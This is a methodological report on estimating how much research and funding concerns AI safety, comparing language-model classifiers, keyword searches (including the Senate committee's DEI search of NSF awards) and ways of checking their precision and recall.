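The prompt specified that labels should reflect a proposal's "primary intellectual purpose", not isolated words. The word "framework", "model" or "theory" alone did not make a project theoretical. A project counted as balanced only if its abstract explicitly linked theory to practice.

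A safety prompt could work the same way. Given Georgetown's definition, a model could tag the Augusta award as safety research even though the abstract never uses the term "AI". It could also reject the EU's food safety project, even though that project matches both "AI" and "safety". *Whose Safety?* used a language model because many words change meaning with context. For example, "bias" can be statistical or social.

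Word matching can miss most of the papers on a topic that researchers describe in many different ways. A group of European universities wrote search queries for papers relevant to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, with feedback from 244 senior researchers. *AI for mapping multi-lingual research papers* reports that the queries had an average precision of 70% but an average recall of only 14%. A search with those averages would report a fifth of the true number of papers (14% divided by 70%). The development goals are broader than AI safety, so a good list of safety terms might do better.

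### The conference tracker

The largest published counts of AI safety research by language model cover papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, presents a tracker of three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A model called DeepSeek V4 Flash read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that the conferences had accepted since 2019. It put each paper in one of four classes:

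- AI safety, which covers the most advanced AI systems and misalignment (AI that pursues goals people did not intend)
- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The model labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

| Year | Safety share | Papers labelled as safety | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
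| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place, but this probably matters little because the three conferences have similar safety shares. A bigger limitation is that the tracker covers only papers accepted for the main conferences, while much safety research appears in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. Control, for example, accounts for only nine of the 2,328 papers.

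The developers revised the prompt to fit their criteria, but the post includes no comparison with hand-coded papers, so the tracker's precision and recall are unknown. Such a comparison would be fairly easy because they published the prompts, the labels and the model's explanations.

The 25-fold rise in the safety share depends heavily on the nine safety papers the model found from 2019. If it missed another nine that year, the true rise was about 12-fold. The increase since 2023 is much more reliable, because it would take hundreds of wrong labels to produce it.

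### Why the tracker and Georgetown differ

Over similar years, the tracker's safety share is lower than the one from Georgetown's trained classifier. ETO reports that about 45,000 papers from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of AI research, concerned safety. The tracker's 4.2% average is higher because it includes 2024 to 2026, when the safety share was highest.

| Period | Conference tracker | Georgetown |
|---|---|---|
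| Up to 2023 | 0.9% | about 2% |
| 2019 to 2024 | 1.9% | just under 3% (estimate) |
| 2019 to 2026 | 4.2% | no figure |

For 2019 to 2024, an estimated 2.8% of AI papers are about safety, or roughly 56,000 out of about 2 million. The safety count is inferred from the ETO results page. The total is inferred from ETO's latest update, which puts the number of papers on AI in medicine at nearly 200,000, or roughly 10% of AI research.

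Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the definitions. Georgetown counts robustness, explainability and unwanted bias as safety, while the tracker puts most of that work in other classes. *Whose Safety?*, which defines safety almost as narrowly as the tracker does, compared its labels with those in *Mind the Gap!*, a 2026 study by Roytburg and Miller that used a broad definition. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, only 27% were also safety under the narrow definition. Another 31% fell under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics. Both studies labelled these same papers, so the venues can't explain the difference. The definitions may not explain all of it either, because the studies used different models and Roytburg and Miller searched by keyword first.

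The choice of venues may have the opposite effect. If only 27% of Georgetown's safety papers met the narrow definition, those papers would make up less than 1% of AI research, compared with the tracker's 1.9% for the same years. Safety research in the narrow sense would then be more common at leading conferences than elsewhere. This is plausible, because AI research includes many applied papers in fields such as medicine. But the calculation uses a percentage from a different set of papers and leaves out any papers that fit the narrow definition but were missed by Georgetown's classifier.

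Nobody has isolated the effect of the method. An analyst could do so by having a language model apply Georgetown's definition to a few thousand conference papers and comparing the results with Georgetown's published tags for them. Hand coding the papers on which the two disagreed would then show which method made more errors.

The definition of safety affects how fast the safety share grows as well as how large it is. *Whose Safety?* counts an attack on a narrow image classifier as reliability research but an attack on a large language model as safety research. When researchers who study such attacks switch from image classifiers to language models, the safety share rises even if they are working on much the same problem.

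### How *Whose Safety?* checked its labels

*Whose Safety?* (November 2026) examines whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black communities. It covers 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. It defines safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk, and ethics research as work on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

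The study labelled papers in two stages. In the first, a cheap model with a short prompt assigned each paper to one of four classes. The model was instructed to label unclear cases as safety or ethics, because the second stage could remove wrongly kept papers but not recover lost ones. This stage kept 8,374 papers, including 3,172 on safety. The second stage used a longer prompt with worked borderline cases to score how central the topic was to each paper, and the study dropped papers in which it was only a side note. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Using the long prompt only on papers that passed the first stage cut the cost by about 81%.

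By this count, the safety share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics at 6.0%. The tracker's 2025 figure of 6.1% is reassuringly close, but the two counts are far from independent. They use models from the same developer and nearly the same four classes, and all 17 of the tracker's safety subtopics also appear in *Whose Safety?*.

To check the labels, the study used Gemma 4, a model from a different family, to rerun both stages on samples of papers. One author then read every sampled paper for which the two models differed on an important label.

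| Decision | Agreement between models | Cohen's kappa | Disagreements in which the author supported the study's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the paper as safety or ethics | 98% | 0.89 | 12 of 30 |
| Topic central enough to count | 85% | 0.46 | 29 of 34 |

Agreement of 98% still leaves room for many errors, because 2% of the collection is about 1,400 papers, a sixth of the number that the first stage kept. The author overruled the study's label in 18 cases at this stage, and in all of them the study had kept a paper that it should have dropped. This fits the instruction to keep doubtful papers, and the second stage may have removed many such papers.

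*Whose Safety?* acknowledges that the check can't detect papers that both models labelled wrongly. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes. Only one author made the human judgements, so there is no figure for how often two people would agree. The study gives good evidence that its labels don't depend on one model, but it doesn't measure precision or recall for safety research.

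### Two classifiers used on grants

The study of NSF education awards includes a stronger check of the model's labels. GPT-4 labelled 8,642 awards and gave 7,681 of them a confidence of at least 0.80. The researchers ran the other 961 through a stricter prompt, and people read the 280 that were still unresolved. Two experts then coded 600 of the labelled awards without seeing the model's labels. The model matched the final human label on 522 of them, or 87%, with a kappa of 0.80.

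| Category | Share of awards | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 28% | 85% | 87% |
| Practical | 48% | 88% | 94% |
| Balanced | 24% | 87% | 76% |

These scores suggest that a language model can handle the style of award abstracts. But all three categories are common, unlike safety research. The model wrongly labelled 18 of the 438 other awards in the test as balanced, a false-positive rate of about 4%. If only 5% of awards were balanced and the error rates stayed the same, precision for that category would fall from 87% to about 49%. If safety awards were equally rare, a safety tag with the same error rates would be wrong for about half the awards it was applied to.

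In *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*, published in November 2025, the OECD relied on researchers' own assessments of their work instead of a written definition. In a 2021 survey, researchers had reported which of the UN's 17 development goals their research contributed to. The OECD's *Bibliometric Indicators, By Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs)* (2025) explains that the team used these answers to train SciBERT, a small language model already trained on scientific papers. The classifier gives each text a probability for every goal and for "none", but doesn't give reasons.

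The classifier's main benefit, according to the OECD's *Government support and policies for sustainable innovation*, is that it can link basic research to a goal the project description never mentions. A similar survey could ask AI researchers whether their projects contribute to safety, and might find work in verification or control that they describe in other terms. But researchers may overstate how relevant their work is. Relatively few of those surveyed said their research was relevant to none of the 17 goals, and many AI researchers might likewise say their work makes AI safer.

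The OECD divides each project's money between goals according to the probabilities. The total for a goal is

total = A₁p₁ + A₂p₂ + A₃p₃ + …

where A is the amount of each award and p is the probability that it serves the goal. An award of $1 million with a probability of 0.3 adds $300,000. This avoids an arbitrary choice for mixed projects, but the total is only as good as the probabilities. Suppose 10,000 AI awards of $500,000 each include 100 safety awards, worth $50 million. If a classifier gave all the safety awards a probability of 1 and every other award a probability of 0.02, it would report $149 million, nearly three times the true amount.

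The OECD has applied the classifier to projects from 19 countries and the EU, but its notes on the results give no accuracy figure for project descriptions. The accuracy of the education labels can't be used instead, because the two classifiers have different categories and training. Neither classifier targets AI safety.

The OECD also describes a classifier that the Research Council of Norway built to find projects with large environmental benefits or harms. Two or three staff members read each of 559 projects, and on about 20% of the projects, two of them strongly disagreed about at least one category. The council adjusted the classifier so that false positives and false negatives would balance, because it wanted totals rather than a list of projects. However, the test set contained only a tenth of the 559 projects. If 5% of the test projects had belonged to a category, the council would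 have had about three examples to check the balance with.

### Advantages and weaknesses

The clearest advantage of language models is the labor they save. At five minutes per abstract, one person would need about 4,650 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, to read the abstracts of the tracker's papers. A model can read them all and reread them under a different definition. It can also apply an English definition to Japanese or Spanish abstracts, so analysts would not have to translate a keyword list, though they would still need to test the model's accuracy in each language.

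Publishing the model's reason for each label makes errors easier to find. Someone who disagrees with a label can see whether the model misread the abstract or applied a rule they reject. But a model can write a plausible reason for a wrong label, so the reason doesn't prove the label is right. The evidence field in the education prompt is more useful here, because a program can check whether the quoted phrase appears in the abstract.

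A small change to the prompt can change the result substantially. In the first trial of the education study, reviewers judged that the model had wrongly labelled 38 of 240 awards, or 15.8%, as balanced. The researchers then changed the prompt to require an explicit link between theory and practice, and the figure fell to 6.9% in a new sample of 320 awards. In the second trial, the model also classed some practical projects as theoretical because they mentioned measurement, and fixing that took a third version of the prompt. An unnoticed error of nine percentage points, roughly the difference between the two trials, would be larger than a topic that makes up 5% of awards.

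*Whose Safety?* reports an AI safety share of 4.6% over the whole period when the instruction was to keep doubtful papers, and 3.1% after a stricter second stage. Both figures are reasonable answers to slightly different questions, but an analyst who published only one would hide how much the result depended on the instructions.

A company can also update or withdraw a model, and nobody could then repeat the original labelling exactly. This is a particular risk with GPT-4, since OpenAI hasn't released the model for others to run. Analysts can keep a copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Even then, two runs may give different labels. *Whose Safety?* ran its models at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers.

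Models also often give high confidence to wrong labels in borderline cases. The confidence scores in the education study helped somewhat. The published counts imply that the model had labelled all 567 awards with a definite label but low confidence as balanced, the hardest category. But in the blind test, the model labelled 39 of the 162 truly balanced awards as theoretical or practical. Since it had given no theoretical or practical labels with low confidence on the first pass, most of these errors were probably confident. In a separate check, reviewers rejected 11 of 150 high-confidence labels. At that rate, about 560 of the 7,681 high-confidence labels would be wrong.

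Safety research has many such borderline cases, and a better model may not settle them. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* considered scoring papers for their relevance to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), but left the score out because language models were poor at it and even people sometimes disagreed.

### How to check the labels

An analyst who wants to use a language model to tag AI safety awards could check it as follows:

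1. Write the definition and the rules for borderline cases, and develop the prompt on one set of awards.
2. Set aside a random sample of other awards as a reference set, and don't look at the model's labels for these until the prompt is final.
3. Have two people code the reference set independently, without seeing the model's labels or each other's.
4. Report how often the two people agree, then have them settle their differences, with a third person if necessary.
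5. Calculate the model's precision and recall against the settled labels.
6. Run the model again with altered prompts, and report how much the total changes.

The reference set has to be separate because an analyst who keeps revising a prompt will fit it to the awards used for testing. The education study's three trials used as many as 960 awards in total. Unless the researchers excluded these from the 600 in the final test, they may already have used up to one in nine of the test awards to revise the prompt.

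Blind coding matters because people tend to accept a plausible label when they see it. Reviewers accepted 93% of the education study's high-confidence labels, while blind coders agreed with 87% of the labels in their sample. The blind sample's harder cases may explain part of the gap, but 87% is the safer estimate of the labels' accuracy.

The reference set should also include awards that the model didn't flag. For example, if the model flags 500 of 10,000 AI awards, the coders might read 200 of those and 600 of the others.

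| Group | Awards | Read by coders | Safety awards found | Estimated safety awards in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 200 | 160 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 600 | 6 | 95 |

Precision is 80%, and recall is 81% (400 of 495). The estimate of 95 missed awards is based on only six examples, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 44 to 206. Recall could therefore be from 66% to 90%, even if the precision figure is exact. At five minutes per abstract, the two coders would together spend about 133 hours on the 800 awards.

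Sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as among unflagged awards that contain safety terms or that the model labelled with low confidence, can give a narrower interval for the same amount of reading. Each sampled award then has to count for the number of awards it represents. *Whose Safety?* weighted its samples this way when calculating how often its two models agreed.

The altered prompts should test different things. Running the same prompt twice measures how much the model's answers vary by chance. Rewording the definition without changing its meaning, or listing the categories in a different order, shows whether the result depends on details that shouldn't matter. Reversing the rule for doubtful cases shows how many awards lie near the boundary. A second model is also worth trying, but agreement between models can't replace the hand-coded reference set.

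Analysts who want to measure growth should repeat these runs for every year. In *Whose Safety?*, the safety share rose similarly under the inclusive first stage and the stricter second one, which is evidence that the choice between them did not create the trend. If an analyst's total for one year ranged from 300 to 600 awards depending on the prompt, but every prompt showed funding doubling over five years, the growth would be a much more reliable finding than any of the totals.

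## The Senate committee's keyword search of NSF awards

Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, working for Senator Ted Cruz, used keywords to search NSF awards for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a term for efforts to widen participation by women, ethnic minorities and other groups. They published every award the search flagged, which analysts seldom do, so outsiders could check the results. Although the search did not target AI safety research, it is good evidence about tagging because it used the same short public descriptions that a search for AI safety awards would use, and several outsiders then read what it had flagged.

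Senate Commerce Committee staff published their findings in October 2024 in *Division. Extremism. Ideology.*, and Cruz released the full list in February 2025. The list contains 3,483 awards, worth $2.05 billion, that the report says promote either DEI or neo-Marxist ideas about class struggle.

### How the staff built the list

The report describes its method in an appendix, which Democratic staff of the House science committee reprinted in their own critical report. The Senate staff downloaded 32,198 award descriptions from USAspending.gov, the federal spending database. They looked for DEI terms among the most common words and phrases in the descriptions, and added others from two existing glossaries. The published list has 699 terms in five categories: status (145 terms), social justice (172), gender (156), race (188) and environmental justice (38). Some terms, such as "critical race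 theory", have only one likely meaning, but others are everyday words, such as "status", "barrier" and "institutional".

A program tagged each description with the terms it contained, and the staff then removed awards in stages.

| Stage | Awards left | Share of all awards |
|---|---|---|
| All NSF awards in the period | 32,198 | 100% |
| Remove awards with no match | 29,099 | 90.4% |
| Remove awards with a single match | 25,981 | 80.7% |
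| Remove awards that a spreadsheet formula did not confirm | 12,295 | 38.2% |
| Remove awards with a single match again | 6,580 | 20.4% |
| Search for ambiguous words and remove false hits | 3,514 | 10.9% |
| Read 1,461 awards individually and remove 31 | 3,483 | 10.8% |

The spreadsheet formula checked whether separate words formed a relevant phrase. For example, a description that contained "cultural bias" counted, but one that contained "cultural" and "bias" only separately no longer did.

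Removing single matches is similar to the OECD's rule that an abstract needs two ambiguous terms to pass. The committee's first removal had little effect, probably because its list was so long. Suppose each of 699 terms appears by chance, independently, in 0.5% of unrelated descriptions. About 97% of those descriptions would contain at least one term, and 86% at least two. With 13 such terms, the number in Bateyko and Levy's search, only about 0.2% would contain two. A two-term rule therefore needs a short list, and a long list needs a higher threshold.

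Some terms also overlap. "Biased" and "biased towards" are separate entries, so one use of the longer phrase could count as two matches. The appendix doesn't say whether the program counted both, or whether ten uses of "barrier" counted as one match or ten.

Hicks (2025) objected in *Weaponized metascience* that a second pass of the single-match filter should remove nothing, because the first pass removes every award with a single match. Yet the staff reported that the filter removed 3,118 awards and then another 5,715. Hicks concluded that the staff had either misreported the method or made a serious error in their code.

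A more innocent explanation is that the spreadsheet formula, applied between the two passes, cancelled some matches, so an award that began with three could have had one left by the second pass. The formula's example supports this, because neither "bias" nor "cultural" is on the published list as a separate term. The program may have started with a looser list and counted only full phrases later. But the staff published neither the code nor the formula, so nobody can confirm this or repeat the search exactly.

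The search for ambiguous words removed 3,066 awards, nearly half of those still on the list, but the appendix describes it in only one sentence. The staff looked for words with several meanings, such as "barrier" and "black", and removed awards "without true scientific purpose". They presumably meant awards with a true scientific purpose, since the aim was to take scientific projects, such as a study of black holes, off the list.

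Finally, the staff read 1,461 awards, including all those above $1 million. These accounted for 62% of the money on the final list. This was a sensible way to limit errors in the dollar total, but nobody individually read the other 2,053 awards, which were smaller. The staff rejected only 2% of the awards they read. House Science Committee Democrats applied that rate to the rest and estimated that more than 70 awards were on the list by mistake, even by the Senate committee's own standards. However, 2% of the unread awards is about 44. The higher figure appears to include awards that the staff had already read and corrected.

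### What outside readers found

The clearest estimate of the list's precision comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science*. Alexander read the abstracts of 100 randomly chosen awards and judged 40 to be on target, 20 borderline and 40 off target. If only the on-target awards count, precision is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31 to 50% by the Wilson method used earlier for the NSF sample. If the borderline awards also count, precision is 60%, with an interval of about 50 to 69%.

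These intervals cover only sampling error. Alexander was the only rater, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would agree. He rated the whole sample in an hour, or 36 seconds per abstract. He also knew that the committee had flagged every award and that scientists had complained about the list, which could have influenced borderline judgements. Alexander said most cases weren't close, but testing that would require someone else to code the same awards.

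At 40% precision, about 1,390 of the flagged awards would be on target, or 4.3% of all the awards searched. Alexander's figure of 2 to 3% seems to be a slip. Both percentages exclude awards the search missed. Nobody appears to have read a sample of the 28,715 awards the search didn't flag, so its recall is unknown. If 2% of those were on target, the search missed about 570 awards and its recall was about 71%.

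ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, used one of the models behind ChatGPT to reread the whole list. Its reporters told the model to act as an investigative journalist looking for Marxist propaganda, "woke ideology" or DEI, and to describe how each award might fit. They were most interested in the awards where the model found nothing to describe, and read the full summaries of those and many others. Because the prompt encouraged the model to find a connection, a blank answer is fairly good evidence of a false hit. ProPublica's examples show how the search went wrong, but we can't tell from them how often it did, because they are not a random sample and ProPublica didn't publish a count of the blanks.

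House Science Committee Democrats also found that about 14% of the award descriptions were duplicates. The list therefore probably includes some joint projects more than once, which inflates the count even where the labels are right. For example, the Senate report cites three award numbers for one project on AI education for Black girls.

### Words with technical meanings

Many false hits came from terms that mean something different in science or medicine. In several of ProPublica's examples, the description contained two such terms, so the award could pass a filter that removed awards with only one match.

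| Project | Terms that probably flagged it | Meaning in the description |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution of mint plants | "diversify", "female" | Plants forming new species; a young scientist on the team |
| Device to stop severe bleeding | "victims", "trauma" | People with gunshot wounds; physical injury |
| Sensors for infectious diseases | "POC", "barrier" | Point of care; part of the sensor |
| Eye tracking for concussion | "traumatic", "status" | Brain injury; a patient's condition |

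These pairs occur because the words are used in the same subjects. A description of emergency medicine is likely to contain both "victims" and "trauma", so the second word adds little evidence about the meaning of the first. The same could happen in a search for AI safety awards if the list included both "failure" and "robust", because engineers use them together in work on bridges and power grids.

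The search for ambiguous words didn't reliably catch even the staff's own examples. The staff had named "barrier" as one, but according to House Science Committee Democrats, the list still includes an award on energy barriers in magnetic materials and another on the barrier to crystal formation in plastics.

Another of their examples is an AI award whose abstract describes deep neural networks as "strongly biased towards" image textures and less reliant on geometric shapes. This bias has nothing to do with the treatment of people, so a search for fairness research that included "biased" would also match the award by mistake. A reader might well count it as robustness research, though, because a network that relies on texture can fail when the texture changes.

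### Passages on public benefit

Alexander attributed about 90% of the off-target awards to a sentence or two about helping women or minorities in an otherwise unrelated project. One study of security flaws in battery-free devices, for example, ended with a plan to promote "equitable outcomes for women in computer science" through a school outreach programme.

NSF asks every applicant to describe the project's "broader impacts", meaning its benefits to society, and judges proposals on these as well as on intellectual merit. Federal law requires the broader impacts criterion and lists seven goals for it, including economic competitiveness, national defence, public understanding of science and wider participation by women and underrepresented groups. Applicants can choose which goals to address, and many write about participation or education. In a letter sent with their report, House Science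 Committee Democrats (2025) said these passages caused most of the flags, but gave no count.

NSF wrote some of the wording that the search matched. A $750,000 project on flooding in Houston probably matched because its description included text from the funding programme that contained the terms "socioeconomic" and "equal opportunity". ProPublica found the same text in more than two dozen other flagged awards. One paragraph of standard text can therefore produce many false hits, and a reader who samples only a few may not notice that they share a cause.

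These passages are hard to remove automatically. The outreach plan comes at the end of the battery-free devices abstract but in the middle of a Villanova University abstract on concussion, before a second technical description. Searching for the phrase "broader impacts" doesn't help either, because many NSF abstracts end with a standard statement that the award met that criterion.

### The committee's defence

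Cruz argued that the passages were part of the problem. He said that DEI requirements had become ubiquitous and took money away from needed research (Carr and Manto, *In War Against DEI in Science, Researchers See Collateral Damage*, Undark and NOTUS, 2025). Anna Krylov, a chemist at the University of Southern California, supported the findings and told The College Fix that non-scientific criteria also affected technical projects, partly through the broader impacts rule. Minding the Campus' *Division, Extremism, and Ideology at the National Science Foundation* called the report's tone "very partisan" but agreed that the report had identified a growing failure of objectivity at NSF.

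When The College Fix asked about the list, Cruz's spokesperson pointed to a $99,791 award to Georgia Tech for work to "disrupt racialized privilege in the STEM classroom". That award is plainly a correct match, but one example is weak evidence of the list's precision. Cruz's office did not respond to questions from ProPublica or to a later query from The College Fix about specific criticisms of the list.

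Much of the dispute over accuracy therefore depends on what counts as a DEI award. If DEI must be a main purpose, Alexander's sample gives a precision of 40 to 60%. If any DEI activity is enough, precision could be as high as 96%, because about 36 of the 40 off-target awards had an outreach passage. That would be close to the 98% of awards that the staff kept after their own reading.

Under the broader definition, however, the list would be mostly correct but have low recall. The search removed awards with a single keyword match, and many of those may have had one sentence about underrepresented students. The list would also overstate the money spent on DEI, because it counts the full value of an award even if outreach is a small part of the work.

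### How the same passages could mislead a search for AI safety

The largest award on the list shows how this could affect a count of AI research. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, which provides computing power for AI and other research, received more than $29 million. The centre's director, William Gropp, suggested to Carr and Manto that the search might have flagged the award because of plans to serve minority-serving institutions and states that receive less research funding. The proposal also attributes "embedded biases" and other inequalities in current AI systems partly to a lack of diversity.

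A search for "AI" near "biases" would tag this award as fairness research. The words have the intended meaning, since the passage is about unfair AI systems, but it explains why access to computers matters and doesn't describe a study of bias. In the Federation of American Scientists' scheme, the award would belong under capabilities, which includes general computing resources. If NSF spent $16 million a year on AI fairness, or 2% of its nearly $800 million for AI, adding this award by mistake would nearly triple that year's total.

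Reading the largest awards by hand would prevent this only if the readers had a clear rule. The Senate staff said they had read every award above $1 million, so someone presumably read this one and kept it. A reader applying Georgetown's rule that safety must be the main subject would exclude it from a count of AI safety research.

Public-benefit passages can also cause errors when the research is relevant. According to Michigan Public's *Sen. Ted Cruz's list of 'woke' science includes self-driving cars* (2025), the flagged awards include a study of how to make self-driving vehicles safer. Futurism quotes the award's description as saying that such vehicles will "reduce mobility barriers for older generations or people with disabilities". Both "barriers" and "disabilities" are on the Senate list. A search for AI fairness might also match this award because it mentions disabled people, although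 the project's subject is safety.

House Science Committee Democrats recommended identifying each award's primary and secondary goals, with help from an open language model if necessary, and separating the research from activities that respond to legal requirements. An analyst looking for AI safety awards could ask the model to quote the research task that justifies each label, and reject any label supported only by a promised benefit. Deleting the passages about benefits before the search would be riskier, because a theoretical project may mention its use in safe AI systems only in those passages.

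House Science Committee Democrats did their own keyword count, which has similar limits. They found that flagged awards containing "artificial intelligence" were worth $217 million, and used this to argue that the list threatened AI research. But the term also appears in the title of the education project for Black girls, which few people would count as research on AI itself. Someone would have to read the awards to find out how much of the $217 million funded AI research.

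### Use of the terms to end grants

In July 2026, NSF told a federal court that it had taken its search terms for terminating grants directly from the Senate report, according to Higher Ed Dive. It had used general criteria instead of assessing each grant individually. The New York Times (2025) had earlier reported that many terminated awards in a public tracking database were also on the Senate list. NSF gave the court a list of grants it had terminated but didn't say which terms had flagged each one, so it's impossible to tell from the terminations which terms produced the most false hits. The terminations gave applicants a reason to avoid the terms, which later became less common in NSF abstracts.

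## Testing a search against awards already known to be safety research

Outsiders could check the awards on the Senate list, but not the ones it had missed. Any search for AI safety awards has the same problem, because reading the results doesn't show which safety awards the search failed to find. An analyst can estimate what a search misses by running it on awards that a funder made specifically for safety research, or by reading a random sample of the awards it rejected.

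### Eleven projects from a safety programme

NSF ran the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. In the call for proposals, NSF planned to spend $20 million over fiscal years 2023 and 2024, in awards of up to $1.5 million. It defined learning-enabled systems as those with machine learning components, and excluded proposals that studied them without also focusing on their safety. An analyst can therefore treat the programme's awards as safety research without classifying them by hand.

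When NSF announced the first 11 projects, it gave each one's title and a description of one or two sentences. The table below shows which projects three short keyword lists catch in that text. It is an illustration made for this reference, not a published result. The lists are:

- Alignment list: the phrase "AI safety" or the word "alignment"
- Technical list: any word beginning with "robust", "verif" or "interpretab"
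- Safe-learning list: a word beginning with "safe" and the word "learning", anywhere in the text

| Project (first university named) | Alignment list | Technical list | Safe-learning list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-aware learning (Wisconsin–Madison) | – | – | Yes |
| Safety supervisor for robots (Princeton) | – | – | – |
| Power systems (Virginia Tech) | – | – | Yes |
| Distributional reinforcement learning (Michigan) | – | – | Yes |
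| Conformal safe reinforcement learning (Pennsylvania) | – | – | Yes |
| Generative AI safety (Harvard) | Yes | – | – |
| Safe learning for autonomous systems (Illinois) | – | – | Yes |
| Offline design and online adaptation (Pennsylvania) | – | – | Yes |
| Stress tests for self-driving software (Virginia) | – | – | Yes |
| Safety assessment (Nebraska–Lincoln) | – | Yes | Yes |
| Safety constraints for generative AI (UCLA) | – | Yes | – |
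| Total | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Together, the three lists catch 10 of the 11 awards. All three miss Princeton's project, which would monitor self-driving cars and home robots and step in when necessary. Its description contains neither "AI" nor "learning".

Small differences in word endings can change which awards a list catches. The UCLA description contains the phrase "align AI systems with human values", so the alignment list would have caught it with "align*" in place of "alignment". If the safe-learning list matched only the whole word "safe", and not "safety", it would catch four projects instead of eight. The technical list does badly partly because the descriptions are short. None contains a word beginning with "robust", although robustness is the first kind of safety named in the call. All three lists would probably score higher on full abstracts, so a real test should use those.

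An AI filter would also remove some of these projects. The nine AI terms that the Federation of American Scientists used for its NSF sample match only six of the 11 descriptions. The other five mostly use "learning-enabled" where others might write "machine learning". Adding this filter to the safe-learning list leaves only four projects and cuts recall from 73% to 36%.

With so few projects, these percentages are very rough. Even if the 11 were a random sample of similar awards, the 95% interval around 73% would run from 43% to 90%. The result also depends on whether the analyst counts projects or records. If each partner university had its own award record, the safe-learning list would match 14 of 18 records, or 78%, without finding any more research. Counting each project once is better, because partners usually share an abstract. The programme also took proposals for a second round in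 January 2024, and adding the awards from that round would make the test more precise.

### Why known awards flatter a search

Applicants to a safety programme have good reason to repeat the wording of its call. In this case, NSF told them to begin their titles with "SLES", the programme's initials, and the title in Augusta University's record includes it. A search for "SLES" might therefore find every award in the programme, and so have a recall of 100% on this test, while finding almost no safety research anywhere else.

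The same effect appears in less obvious forms. All 11 titles contain a word beginning with "safe", and five of the projects use "learning-enabled" in the title or description. The call also required applicants to state their notion of "end-to-end" safety, and the Nebraska project will provide "end-to-end" safety assessments, according to its description. A partial check is to delete the call's most distinctive term, "learning-enabled", before running the search. The safe-learning list then catches six projects instead of eight.

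Researchers who apply to a general programme in robotics or control have no such reason to write "safe" or "learning-enabled". They may describe similar work as research on reliability, stability or rare events, so a list that does well on the 11 projects could miss most of it. The programme that funded the 11 projects also excluded research on securing AI systems against adversaries, so its awards can't be used to test whether a search finds that kind of work.

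Two other safety programmes show how much the result depends on the funding call. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 projects in its Systemic AI Safety programme. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes ten Canadian projects chosen by CIFAR, a research organisation that receives government money. The next table gives results for the same lists on titles only, since the UK page has no project descriptions.

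| Search | NSF (11 titles) | UK (20 titles) | Canada (10 titles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment list | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Technical list | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Safe-learning list | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| At least one of the three lists | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Any word beginning with "safe" | 11 | 7 | 5 |

The safe-learning list, by far the best on the NSF titles, matches almost nothing in the other two programmes. Its only UK match is a project on "learning from systemic AI safety incidents", in which people do the learning. UK titles such as "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model" and "CLIO: Clinical LLM Integration and Oversight" match none of the lists.

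The search doesn't find some awards because of their subject rather than their wording. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) defines systemic safety as protecting societies and their infrastructure from the risks of AI, as opposed to making the models themselves safer. An analyst with a narrow definition of AI safety would leave out some of the 20 projects, such as one on how wearable devices affect privacy, and shouldn't count them as misses.

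Including the Canadian descriptions in the search changes the ranking again. The alignment list then finds five of the ten projects, the technical list three and the safe-learning list two. The technical list would have found a fourth, a project on AI agents, if "interpretable" were not misspelled "interpretible" in its description.

A search that misses known safety awards needs repair, but one that finds them may still miss safety research funded under general programmes. The awards that the Federation of American Scientists sorted by hand are a useful second test, because they came from across NSF's computing directorate and mostly predate the safety programme. But the team found them by searching for nine AI terms, so they can be used to test a safety tag but not an AI filter.

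### Reading a sample of the rejected awards

A random sample of unflagged awards avoids the bias towards one funder's wording. Suppose a search flags 600 of 20,600 awards, and hand coding shows that 75% of the flagged awards are correct. The search has found 450 safety awards. Coders then read 500 of the 20,000 unflagged awards, chosen at random, and find five on safety. That is 1% of the sample, which implies about 200 missed awards in the whole group:

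recall = 450 / (450 + 200) = 69%

The estimate is imprecise because it depends on five awards. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of unflagged awards that are safety research runs from about 0.43% to 2.3%, or 86 to 464 missed awards. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 49% to 84%.

Each safety award in the sample stands for 40 in the full group, so one borderline decision can noticeably change estimated recall. The estimate would rise to 74% if the coders rejected one of the five, and fall to 62% if they accepted two more. Systematic errors are worse, since coders who wrongly accepted one in every 200 ordinary awards would add about 100 to the estimated number of missed awards and lower estimated recall to 60%. A second person should therefore read every safety award the coders find in this sample, along with the doubtful cases they rejected.

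Even if a sample of 500 contained no missed awards, the full group could still contain about 150, and recall could be as low as 75%.

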